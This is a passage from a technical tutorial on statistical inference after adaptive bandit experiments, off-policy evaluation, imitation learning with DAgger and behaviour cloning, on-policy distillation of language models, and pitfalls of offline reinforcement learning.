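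The bias mainly distorts one-sided tests of tied arms. For three tied arms with normally distributed rewards, a σ of 0.99 and 1,000 rounds of UCB1, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 6.8% of the time when it checks whether an arm falls below some standard, and about 3.2% of the time when it checks whether the arm exceeds it. These rates are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment. In a medical trial, a false alarm of the first kind could lead doctors to abandon a treatment that meets the standard. Two-sided tests are much less affected because the extra false alarms on one side are nearly offset by the shortfall on the other. Adding (1 − 1/m) · σ/f_T to Z would correct the tests, but analysts rarely know m, the number of tied arms.

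The theorem doesn't cover Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy, the Gittins index, contextual bandits or UCB rules with a very small bonus. It also assumes that the gaps between arms stay fixed as T grows. Wang and colleagues expect nearly tied arms to behave like tied ones, but haven't proved it.

### Weighting by the probability of each choice

Random choices make it possible to remove the bias, provided the learner records its probabilities. The *propensity* eₜ(a) is the probability that the policy picks arm a in round t, given everything it has observed so far. *Inverse propensity weighting* estimates the arm's mean reward as

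(1/T) Σ 1(aₜ = a) · rₜ / eₜ(a),

where 1(aₜ = a) is 1 if the learner played arm a in round t and 0 otherwise. If an arm has a 10% chance of selection and the learner plays it, the reward counts ten times, to make up for similar rounds in which the learner played something else. Given the history, each term has an expected value of e · μ/e = μ, so the estimate is unbiased. It also divides by the fixed number T, whereas an ordinary average divides by N, which depends on the results.

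Suppose the third coin toss now goes to the coin that is ahead with probability 0.9 and to the other with probability 0.1. The ordinary average of A's tosses still has an expected value of 0.45. If we average A's first toss with its weighted third toss, the expected value is 0.5. But a single estimate can be far off. If A starts with tails, B starts with heads, and A gets the third toss and lands heads, that toss counts as 1/0.1 = 10 and the estimate is (0 + 10)/2 = 5.

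*Doubly robust* estimates reduce this variance by starting from a prediction mₜ of the arm's reward, based only on earlier rounds, and weighting only the error of the prediction. The score for round t is

sₜ = mₜ + 1(aₜ = a) · (rₜ − mₜ) / eₜ(a).

If the recorded propensities are right, the average score is unbiased however bad the predictions are. Good predictions reduce variance most when rewards vary little compared with their mean. For ratings with a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 1 and a propensity of 0.1, a perfect prediction of the mean reduces the variance of each term from 154 to 10. For clicks at a rate of 5%, a perfect prediction of the mean reduces the variance by less than 5%.

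### Restoring a normal distribution

An unbiased estimate can still have a misleading *confidence interval*. An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the errors are roughly normal. In the two-stage trial with 90% and 10% propensities, the variance of the weighted estimate is about 1.6/T if the arm was ahead at the halfway point and 6/T if it was behind (for rewards with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1). The errors therefore follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one, which isn't normal.

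Hadad and colleagues fix this by weighting the scores a second time. Their estimate is

Σ hₜsₜ / Σ hₜ, for example with hₜ = √eₜ(a).

A score's variance is roughly σ²/eₜ, so every term hₜsₜ has about the same variance. The error divided by its estimated standard error then approaches a normal distribution. In the two-stage trial, the second weighting also reduces the variance in the unlucky case from 6/T to about 3.8/T. These weights introduce a small bias, which disappears as the experiment gets longer. Hadad and colleagues also give more elaborate weights that do better for arms the learner rarely plays.

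The method needs an *exploration floor*, a minimum propensity for every arm. The floor may shrink over time, but it must shrink more slowly than 1/t. Hadad and colleagues simulated three arms using Thompson sampling with a floor of (1/3) · t^(−0.7). This floor guarantees each arm only about 35 plays on average in 100,000 rounds, so it reduces total reward only slightly. But by the last round, a single play can have an inverse propensity weight of nearly 9,500, which is why the second weighting matters.

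In these simulations, ordinary intervals around the sample mean covered the true mean far too rarely when the arms were equal or nearly equal. The adaptively weighted intervals had roughly the right coverage, even for an arm with only about 50 plays. Doubly robust estimates without the second weighting were unbiased but had large errors and wide intervals. The sample mean often had a smaller typical error than the adaptively weighted estimate, especially when the arms differed clearly, so it may be the better choice for someone who needs only a single best guess.

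The same idea works for regression models, which an analyst might use to test whether an advertisement that attracts clicks also leads to sales. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) weights each observation by the square root of a fixed reference probability divided by its propensity. With two arms and a reference of 1/2, an observation with a propensity of 0.1 gets a weight of 2.24, and one with 0.9 gets 0.75. The proof assumes that the regression model has the correct form.

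Some experiments don't need these repairs. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) considers a learner that picks arms at random for a while and then settles on fixed propensities. The ordinary average has a nearly normal distribution if the first phase is a vanishing share of a long experiment, but not if it is half of the experiment. Hadad and colleagues warn against relying on propensities to settle quickly, because the time this takes depends on the unknown gaps between arms.

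### When the rule leaves nothing to chance

Inverse propensity weighting fails for deterministic rules such as UCB1, whose propensities are always 0 or 1. Every observed reward gets a weight of 1, and no weight corrects for the rounds in which the arm could not be selected. If UCB1 showed article A to 30% of visitors and 6% of those visitors clicked, the method would estimate A's click rate at 1.8%. The estimate may be more sensible if A's propensity is set to the share of past visitors who saw it, but Hadad and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee the estimate will be normally distributed.

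The simplest solution is to make a small share of choices at random. If a site with two articles chooses at random for 10% of visitors and follows UCB1 for the rest, every propensity is at least 5% and no weight exceeds 20. Ordinary averages and confidence intervals are also valid when computed from the random choices alone.

For data already collected by a deterministic rule, one can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … with

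P(μ lies outside Cₙ for some n) ≤ α.

Bibaut and Kallus explain why this works for bandits. An arm's rewards, listed in the order the learner received them, are independent draws, and only the length of the list depends on the results. Intervals that are valid for all lengths at once are therefore valid for whatever length the learner reaches. They also let the experimenter stop at any time, even because the results look good.

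One simple construction for rewards between 0 and 1 gives the interval after n plays an error probability of α/(n(n + 1)). These probabilities add up to α, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval of

average ± √(ln(2n(n + 1)/α) / (2n)).

After 1,000 plays with α = 0.05, this is ±0.094, three times as wide as the usual interval of ±0.031 for an arm that succeeds half the time. Better constructions are narrower, but Bibaut and Kallus say that exact sequences still tend to be very wide in practice. Exact sequences also require a known limit on the range or variability of rewards. To compare two arms, one can build a 97.5% sequence for each and subtract one interval from the other, which gives at least 95% coverage for the difference.

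Simulation is another option when rewards are 0 or 1. The analyst simulates the algorithm many times for each possible combination of success rates and keeps the combinations for which the real result would not be unusual. Two articles with click rates from 0 to 10% in steps of 0.1 percentage points give about 10,000 combinations to simulate, but ten articles give about 10²⁰, so the method is practical only for small problems.

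### Evaluating a policy that never ran

*Off-policy evaluation* uses a log from one policy to estimate how another would have performed. Let π(a|x) be the probability that the new policy picks action a in context x. The basic estimate is

V̂ = (1/T) Σ [π(aₜ|xₜ) / eₜ(aₜ|xₜ)] · rₜ.

In the earlier news site example, the old policy showed A to 90% of visitors and B to 10%, while the new one would show A to 20% and B to 80%. Each visitor who saw A gets a weight of 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22, and each who saw B gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8. The expected estimate is 4.4%, the new policy's true click rate. But 100,000 logged visits give only about as much precision as 16,000 visits under the new policy, because most of the estimate comes from the 10% of visitors who saw B. When a policy makes a long series of choices, the ratios multiply, which can make the variance much larger.

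Doubly robust estimation reduces the variance of the estimate if a model can predict rewards well. For each visitor, it takes the reward the model predicts under the new policy and adds the model's weighted error on the action the old policy took.

Every weighting method requires *overlap*, meaning that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the old policy never showed article C and the new one would show it to 10% of visitors, the log alone can't narrow the new policy's click rate to a range smaller than 10 percentage points. A model can predict C's click rate, but the log has no data for checking the prediction. Overlap must also hold for each kind of visitor, so it fails if the old policy showed the football article only to football fans and the new one would show it to others.

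Confidence intervals are harder to calculate when the old policy was itself learning, because the variance of the estimate's terms changes with the policy. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues, 2021) divides each doubly robust term by an estimate of its standard deviation, calculated from earlier data. The proof requires an exploration floor that shrinks no faster than 1/√t, and sometimes a stricter one.

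They tested the method on 57 classification datasets, treating each class as an arm and a correct classification as a success. In each of 64 repetitions, an epsilon-greedy learner collected 10,000 rounds of data. The test was severe because the learner's exploration rate of 0.01 · t^(−1/3) produces only about seven random choices in that many rounds. They then evaluated four fixed policies with intervals meant to have 95% coverage. Their method had better coverage overall than the five alternatives, and ordinary doubly robust estimation came second. The difference was largest when the old and new policies were unlike each other or the reward model was poor. With 64 repetitions, coverage on any one dataset has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so the overall pattern is better evidence than the individual results.

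These methods evaluate fixed policies, but an organisation may instead want to know how well a learning algorithm performs on average across runs. The rewards from one run can be misleading. If a greedy news site gets stuck on article B, its 100,000 visitors give a click rate of 4% with an interval of only ±0.12 points. That interval doesn't account for the possibility that another run would have found A. Reweighting doesn't help, because the algorithm that collected the data is also the one being evaluated, so every weight is 1.

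*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the data to build a simulator of the arms, runs the algorithm in it 20,000 times, and then widens the interval to allow for errors in the simulator. In tests with 1,000 repetitions and 90% target coverage, this method had reliable coverage, while standard off-policy methods often had much less than 90%. One test used data from a trial of payments for taking part in phone surveys in Uganda. With 250 participants, the simulation method had accurate coverage and all the standard methods had too little. The simulation method's intervals are often wider than those of the alternatives, and so far it handles only bandits without contexts.

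### What to log and check

A site should save the following when it makes each choice, since it may be impossible to reconstruct later:

- the context exactly as the policy received it
- the actions available at that moment and the probability of each
- the action taken and the version of the policy
- the outcome and its time, including outcomes that never arrived.

Thompson sampling doesn't calculate propensities as it runs, so the site has to estimate them by drawing repeatedly from the posterior. With 1,000 draws, an estimate of a 1% propensity has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the weight could easily be anywhere from 60 to 270 instead of 100. The site can avoid this error by calculating the share of draws in which each article ranks first, then picking an article at random using those shares as the probabilities. It should also set a minimum probability above zero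 for every article.

Before using the log, analysts should check that the recorded propensities are right. The site should have made about 10% of the choices to which the policy gave a 10% probability. The average weight in an off-policy evaluation should also be close to 1. In the example with article C missing from the log, the average would be about 0.9, because the log covers only 90% of what the new policy would do.

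It also helps to calculate the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each observation. For the log in which B's visitors have a weight of 8, the effective sample size is about 15,500 out of 100,000. If it is only a few dozen, or if a handful of observations account for most of the estimate, a normal confidence interval is not trustworthy. Before looking at the rewards, analysts should also decide which arm or policy they will evaluate and when the experiment will end. If they want to be able to stop early, they should use a confidence sequence from the start.

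## Training on the situations the learner itself reaches

Reweighting an old log can't supply data on situations missing from it. A learner that copies an expert faces this problem as soon as it makes a mistake the expert never made. *Behaviour cloning*, the simplest way to copy, trains a model to predict the expert's action from the situation by supervised learning on recorded demonstrations. If a careful driver always keeps to the middle of the road, the recordings contain no example of how to steer back from the edge, but the cloned driver will drift there sooner or later.

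### How small errors add up

Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the T steps of the expert's own runs. Let J be a policy's expected total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound from earlier work by two of them:

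J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The learner passes through the same situations as the expert until its first mistake. The chance that it makes a mistake somewhere in the run is therefore at most the sum of its error rates at each step, which is Tε. After that mistake it may be in unfamiliar situations, so in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss of 1 at each of the remaining steps, for a total of at most T. Multiplying Tε by T bounds the expected extra loss at T²ε. In some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

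Errors can add up in the same way when a model predicts a sequence. Ross and colleagues quote a formula from Kääriäinen for a model that predicts each item from the one before. If the model has an error rate of ε when it receives the correct previous item, the expected number of mistakes when it receives its own predictions can be

T/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε).

In one simple example, a model predicts a sequence of two possible symbols with an error rate of 1% per step, and a wrong input leads to a wrong output unless a second error cancels the first. Over 100 steps, the model makes one mistake on average if its inputs are correct, but about 29 if its inputs are its own outputs. In the second case, it is wrong 43% of the time by step 100. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 steps raises its expected number of mistakes from 0.5 to 1.9, almost four times as many.

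### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

*DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), the method that Ross and colleagues propose, lets the learner act and asks the expert what it should have done. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form a mixed policy that takes the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the action of π̂ᵢ otherwise.
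3. Run the mixed policy for T steps, once or several times.
4. For every situation it reached, record the action the expert would take there.
5. Add these records to D.
6. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D, and return to step 2.
7. After N rounds, keep whichever policy does best in validation.

Designers usually set β₁ = 1, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. In the simplest version, β is zero from then on, so the learner is in control.

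The guarantee has two parts. The first applies to any policy that disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the situations the policy itself reaches. If the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest, letting the learner act for one more step changes the total cost only if the two disagree at that step. If u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the learner's total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

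The second part shows that DAgger finds such a policy. Because each policy is trained on all the data so far, the average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, which we can call ε_N. At least one of the policies must then do about that well on its own situations. With roughly uT rounds, ignoring logarithms, and enough data in each, DAgger therefore produces a policy with

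J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant.

The proof requires a loss function that is strongly convex, as squared error with a suitable penalty is for a linear model.

The number u measures how well the expert can recover from a mistake. With T = 100 and ε_N = 0.01, the middle term is 1 if a mistake loses one step, 5 if the expert needs five steps to recover, and 100 if a mistake in the first step is fatal. In the last case the guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's. The error rate ε_N also isn't directly comparable with behaviour cloning's, because it includes the awkward situations the learner gets into, where the expert may be harder to imitate.

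Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. Five times a second, the learner computed its steering from a 25-by-19-pixel image with a linear formula. A human supplied the correct steering for training. Each of the 20 rounds added about 1,000 labelled images, or one lap. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the human's laps were nearly all alike. With SMILe, an earlier method that chooses at random among policies from different rounds, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

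In the second test, the expert was a program that could simulate the game *Super Mario Bros.* exactly, while the learner received only features of the screen. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned player that ended up pressed against one often stayed there. DAgger's player travelled 2,980 units on average in stages about 4,250 units long. It reached 3,030 when β halved each round, possibly because the expert sometimes freed Mario from places where he would otherwise have produced hundreds of nearly identical records. In a handwriting test, where only one part of the input depended on an earlier prediction, DAgger raised character accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

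These gains require an expert who is available in every round and a setting where a bad early policy does no damage. A video-game kart that falls off the track reappears in the middle, but a real car that leaves the road could crash. Human experts may also find it hard to say how far they would turn a wheel that isn't responding to them.

### When copying is enough

Behaviour cloning is still the more common method, and it can do much better than the T² bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, the usual loss for training language models. The learner picks the policy π that minimises the sum of ln[1/π(a|x)] over all recorded steps, where π(a|x) is the probability π gives the expert's action a in situation x.

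Suppose that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the expert's policy is one of M policies the learner could represent. After n demonstrations, the learner's expected total reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, below the expert's by at most

8R · ln(2M/δ) / n.

The number of steps doesn't appear in this bound. With 1,000 possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the learner loses at most 8.5% of R, whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000. If the reward at each step can be up to 1, R equals T, so the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

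The older bound is still correct, but it allows for a worse pattern of errors. A 1% error rate can mean one mistake in every 100-step run, which may spoil every run, or 100 mistakes in one run out of a hundred, which can spoil only that run. Foster and colleagues directly bound the share of runs that contain any mistake. This share is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting, because both pass through the same situations until they first disagree. Errors on the expert's runs therefore don't multiply when the learner takes over. Minimising the logarithmic loss keeps the share small because it amounts to fitting the probabilities of whole runs.

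The result requires that ln M not grow with T, which holds for a model that uses the same parameters at every step. If each step has its own policy, ln M grows with T, and so does the loss from cloning, but DAgger can do better because its loss depends on u instead of R. If the expert is stochastic, the guaranteed bound on the loss shrinks only as 1/√n. If there are also rewards at every step, the learner may need a number of demonstrations proportional to T², and in the worst case interaction doesn't help.

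The most doubtful assumption is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. If even the best policy available to the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps, ordinary cloning can again lose about RTε. Both game experiments probably violated this assumption. A human driver is unlikely to steer by a linear function of 475 pixels, and the Mario expert used information that the learner never received. The new analysis therefore doesn't explain away DAgger's success in those experiments.

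In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the learner had the same network structure as the expert, so the assumption held by design. With total reward kept on the same scale, the loss didn't grow with the length of the run for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did grow in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the expert, which has to be more complex for longer sequences.

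They also prove that no interactive method can improve on cloning's rate across all sets of policies that meet the assumptions. Interaction can still help in particular problems. In one of their examples, the expert's first move is random in a complicated way, but any bad first move is easy to correct with the second. A cloning algorithm has to learn the complicated move, while DAgger can learn the correction in a few episodes. In another example, one state reveals which of two experts the learner is copying, but the expert never visits it. DAgger doesn't either, so it needs many more episodes than a learner that deliberately explores. Foster and colleagues call both examples somewhat contrived.

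### The student writes and the teacher scores

A language model trained on other people's text has the same problem as the cloned driver. During training, it always continues text that someone else wrote, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*.

*On-policy distillation* applies DAgger's idea to language models. A *student* model writes an answer, and a stronger *teacher* model calculates the probability of every possible next token after each *prefix* (the problem and the answer so far). Where DAgger's expert names one correct action, the teacher supplies a whole distribution. The student usually minimises the *reverse KL*,

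Σₜ Σᵥ π_S(v | sₜ) · ln[π_S(v | sₜ) / π_T(v | sₜ)],

averaged over the student's own answers. Here sₜ is the prefix at position t, v runs over all tokens, and π_S and π_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities. *Forward KL* swaps the two, so that the teacher's probabilities do the weighting.

Calculating the full sum takes a lot of memory. An answer of 8,192 tokens from a model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 has 1.2 billion probabilities, or 2.5 gigabytes at two bytes each. Designers therefore often score only the token yₜ that the student wrote:

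Aₜ = ln π_T(yₜ | sₜ) − ln π_S(yₜ | sₜ).

The student then moves its parameters in the direction Σ Aₜ ∇ln π_S(yₜ | sₜ). If the student gave its token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 90%, the score is 0.59. The student can therefore learn even from a group of answers that are all wrong, which GRPO can't do. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out a drawback of this shortcut in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, which is that the update doesn't account for how a token affects the text that follows.

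Reported gains vary considerably. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter teacher to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student, raising its average score on three mathematics competitions from 41.3% to 46.8%. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three students on worked answers, then distilled into them an 8-billion-parameter teacher that scored 67.1%. The largest student improved from 52.9% to 58.1%, but the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved only from 20.1% to 20.9%.

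Distillation may also make answers less varied. Zhang and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter student's pass@8 fell from 71.5% to 67.2%, although its average accuracy rose. But the two figures were probably calculated differently, because the students' scores before distillation all correspond to whole numbers of solved problems and those after distillation don't. Zhang and colleagues describe an estimate that resamples the eight answers with replacement. When only one of the eight is correct, this estimate misses it about a third of the time. The difference in calculation could account for some or all of the drop.

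### Teachers that continue a mistake

DAgger works because the expert can supply the right action after the learner makes a mistake. A language model used as the teacher predicts how a text continues, so it may not correct an error that is already there. If a student has written that 7 × 8 = 54 and is about to add 6, the teacher may give "60" the highest probability, and the student then gets a good score for continuing from its own error.

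Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested whether distillation helps a 1.7-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems that it solves at most 75% of the time. They trained the student on 904 such problems with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, using several variants of distillation. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. With the same software, a smaller student improved from 43.6% to 48.2% when trained on school mathematics problems that had not been selected this way.

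The evidence that distillation does harm here is weaker than a count of eight out of eight suggests. Most of the results come from 30 competition problems, on which the untrained student scored 46.7% in one evaluation and 40.0% in two others. If the baseline score came from a lucky run, every configuration compared with it would look worse. Three repetitions of one configuration gave changes of −20, −6.7 and 0 points. One of the eight configurations learned from rewards without a teacher, and another imitated reference solutions. The successful comparison used a different student and easier problems, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't isolate the effect of incorrect prefixes. The results do show that a student can come to agree more with its teacher without giving better answers.

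Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a teacher can make the same mistakes as its student when it continues the student's text. In one of their runs, the student and the teacher used different markers to end an answer. Training made the student's marker less likely, but the student almost never wrote the teacher's marker, so it didn't learn that one either. Its answers became longer and more repetitive while its overlap with the teacher stayed high. The teacher also began to repeat itself when continuing these answers, but rarely did when starting from the original problem. Either giving both models the same marker or ignoring the updates at the end of each answer prevented the collapse.

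One remedy is to have the teacher write the beginning of some answers, so that the student practises continuing from sound text. Xing and colleagues combine this with a check on whether the student's tokens are plausible under the teacher, and use reverse KL mainly where they are. The combination raised the average score in their mathematics tests from 46.8% to 49.9%.

### Which errors, facts and skills transfer

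Reverse KL has trouble teaching anything that the student hardly ever does. Suppose that the teacher takes some option with probability q and the student with probability p. For a choice between two options, a step of size η changes the student's log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], by about

- 2η · p(1 − p) · {ln[q/(1 − q)] − ln[p/(1 − p)]} under reverse KL,
- 2η · (q − p) under forward KL.

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the change is 0.008η under reverse KL and 0.4η under forward KL, which is about 50 times as large. Both objectives have the same ideal solution, p = q, but training with reverse KL may take far longer to reach it.

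This slowness can keep a student from learning its teacher's errors. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to leave the last item off a list in about 20% of their answers, an error that the students almost never made. After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rates by 13 to 23 percentage points, and reverse KL had raised them by less than 0.05 points. To test the explanation, they made the reverse-KL update larger at the point where the list could end, without changing its direction. The students then learned the error in both pairs of models tested.

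The protection is temporary and easily lost. When training lasted 210 steps, three of eight runs with one model ended up making the error as often as the teacher. Students from the same model family that already made the error in as little as 0.11% of answers reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. The simple formula doesn't predict these speeds well, because all of a model's choices depend on the same parameters. A standard test, in which the student always writes its most likely token, can also miss the error, as it did with one family of models, so designers should check randomly sampled answers as well.

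The same obstacle applies to useful facts as to errors. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) built artificial "facts" from tables of random digits, which a model can memorise but not work out. They separated these facts from the skill of combining known facts in a branching calculation. With reverse KL, students of a teacher that had the skill solved 79% of problems with unfamiliar branching structures, compared with under 1% for a control group. Students of a teacher that had memorised extra facts recalled only 13% of them.

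Switching to forward KL raised recall from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the prefixes made almost no difference to recall. For the branching skill, student-written prefixes made correct solutions more likely under both objectives.

Tang and Yang found a similar pattern outside the artificial task. They distilled a student from a teacher that had learned the answers to 809 questions about recent events. The teacher scored 84.6% on these questions, but the student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. In a separate run with a mathematics teacher, the student's accuracy on 201 competition problems rose from 17.4% to 23.9%, a gain of 13 problems. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since one model did learn a third of the artificial facts with reverse KL. Li and colleagues' longer runs also suggest that more training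 might transfer some of the remaining facts.

Switching to forward KL can fail. When Xing and colleagues used it alone, calculating it over only the teacher's most likely tokens to save memory, their student's average score fell to 1.4%. They say the omitted tokens distorted the updates. Zhang and colleagues did better by using forward KL only where the student gives too little probability to tokens the teacher prefers. This raised average mathematics scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points over ordinary distillation and made each training step 2.5% to 6.8% slower. Mixtures can also teach both facts and skills. The best one Tang and Yang tried reached 64% on new facts and 86% on new structures.

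### Choosing where the training data come from

It makes sense to start with fixed demonstrations, because they are easy to reuse and can be collected without running a poor policy. The designer can then run the cloned policy somewhere safe and have the expert label a few hundred of the situations it reaches. If the learner disagrees with the expert 1% of the time on the expert's runs and 1.5% on its own, more demonstrations are probably enough. If it disagrees 15% of the time on its own runs, or if performance has stopped improving as demonstrations accumulate, the learner needs data from the situations it reaches itself.

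Interactive labels are worth collecting when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. They are especially useful when the expert has information or abilities that the learner lacks, because the learner then can't avoid mistakes by copying the expert more closely. When errors are dangerous, the expert should keep control for much of the early training and hand it over gradually.

For language models, on-policy distillation suits a student that already writes reasonable answers but needs to use its knowledge more reliably. A student that is far from its teacher should first train on teacher-written text, so that it produces the teacher's preferred tokens often enough for reverse KL to reinforce them. Teacher-written text or forward KL is also better for teaching new facts. On problems that the student nearly always fails, its attempts give the teacher mostly wrong prefixes to score,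 so it makes sense to have the teacher write the opening steps and to judge progress by correct answers on new problems.

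## Learning from experience while the policy changes

Collecting new attempts after every change to the policy is slow, so most reinforcement learners reuse data from earlier versions of the policy. They also have to judge actions whose rewards arrive many steps later, usually by training one estimate of future reward to match another. Both shortcuts greatly reduce the amount of new data needed, but they can let errors persist or grow.

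### Training one estimate on another

Let Q(s, a) be the learner's estimate of the total discounted reward it will receive after taking action a in state s. After each step, *Q-learning* replaces this estimate with

Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and α the step size. The estimate moves towards a target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which consists of one observed reward and an estimate of everything that follows. Using an estimate as a target is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the learner use single steps recorded under any earlier policy, without waiting for the end of an episode.

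The maximum in the target is too high on average, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose all three actions in the next state are worth 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates then averages about 0.85. The target carries this error back to the previous state, where taking another maximum adds to it. If the learner makes the same kind of error in every state and γ = 0.99, its estimates ten steps earlier are about 8 too high.

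*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found substantial overestimates of this kind in some Atari games when it examined DQN, the early neural-network learner that scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its remedy, Double DQN, uses the target

r + γ · Q⁻(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a′).

Q⁻ is the *target network*, an older copy of the network that the learner refreshes only occasionally. The current network picks the action and the older copy evaluates it. If their errors were independent, the bias in the example would disappear. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the bias falls only from 0.85 to 0.76. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as a partial remedy. The target network also keeps the targets still for a while, which makes learning more stable.

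### Errors that a fixed log can't correct

Like the greedy news site, a learner that chooses its own actions corrects many overestimates by acting on them, but an *offline* learner can't, because it has only a fixed log. Its policy favours whatever the network overrates most, often an action with few or no records in the log. Researchers call such mistakes *extrapolation error*.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 tries of action A with an average reward of 0.5, ten tries of B with an average of 0.6, and one try of C with a reward of 0.9. A greedy learner picks C because of a single result. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, a cautious learner might subtract two standard errors from each average. The scores are then 0.47, 0.28 and −0.1, so it picks A. An upper confidence bound adds this margin instead of subtracting it, which makes sense only for a learner that can test its guesses.

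*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies similar caution to neural networks by lowering the estimated values of actions that the policy favours. If the policy changes slowly and certain other conditions hold, its estimated value is then no higher than its true value. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) instead keeps the policy close to the actions in the log. Either method can miss a good action that is rare in the log.

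*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms by training them on Atari logs from a single policy. They did worse than both an online DQN and the policy that produced the logs. A new version of a method that stays close to the logged data did best.

### Two networks with the same data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much it matters that a learner produces its own data. They trained pairs of Double DQN learners on Atari games. In each pair, the active learner played, and both learners trained on its data in the same batches and the same order. The two networks differed only in their random starting weights, yet the passive learner usually failed to play well, a failure called the *tandem effect*. After 100 million steps, the two learners' greedy policies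 disagreed in more than 75% of states on average across 57 games.

Bootstrapping enlarges the passive learner's errors, because the learner calculates its targets from its own faulty estimates, but it isn't the main cause of the failure. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive learner the active learner's targets, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active learner, but it still failed in all but the easiest games.

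The different starting weights don't explain it either. In a *forked* version of the experiment, the researchers froze a trained learner's policy and let a copy of its network continue training on data from that policy. The copy began with the same skill, but its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. It collapsed even when the researchers trained it to predict the rewards that had actually followed each action, without bootstrapping.

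This leaves scarce data combined with a network that generalises badly from them. A fixed policy that picks one of 18 actions at random 1% of the time takes only about 9,400 non-greedy actions in a million steps. The network's value estimates for those actions therefore depend largely on what it has learned about other actions. If it overestimates even a few of them, its greedy policy leads to states the data don't cover.

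Other controls support this explanation. The passive learner performed closer to the active one when the active one acted more randomly, and fell further behind when it made more updates on the same data. It did as well as the active learner when it used the first four of the active network's five layers and trained only the last. The gap also shrank substantially when the passive learner generated 10% to 20% of its training data by acting itself, and disappeared when it generated half.

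Most of these controls used only four games. Storing more data slowed the decline, and Ostrovski and colleagues note that earlier work had trained strong offline policies on records of 200 million steps. Their conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset therefore goes well beyond their evidence. The experiment still gives a good reason to mix in some data from the current policy when possible.

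### Too much training on early data

Even a learner that collects its own data can rely too heavily on its oldest data. Many learners store their experience in a *replay buffer* and draw random batches from it. Suppose a learner updates once per step on a batch of 256 records. After a million steps, it has used the record from step 1,000 about 1,770 times and the record from step 900,000 about 27 times.

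In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case by updating a learner 100,000 times on its first 100 steps of experience with a simulated four-legged robot, then training it normally. It still performed badly after almost a million new steps. In a separate test, they gave a failing learner's buffer of stored experience to a new network, which quickly learned to run, so the buffer contained what a learner needed but the old network couldn't use it.

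They therefore proposed *resets*, in which the learner periodically re-randomizes the weights in some or all of its network but keeps the buffer. On 26 Atari games, resets raised one method's typical score from 0.380 to 0.478, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Performance drops after each reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well seriously harmed performance.

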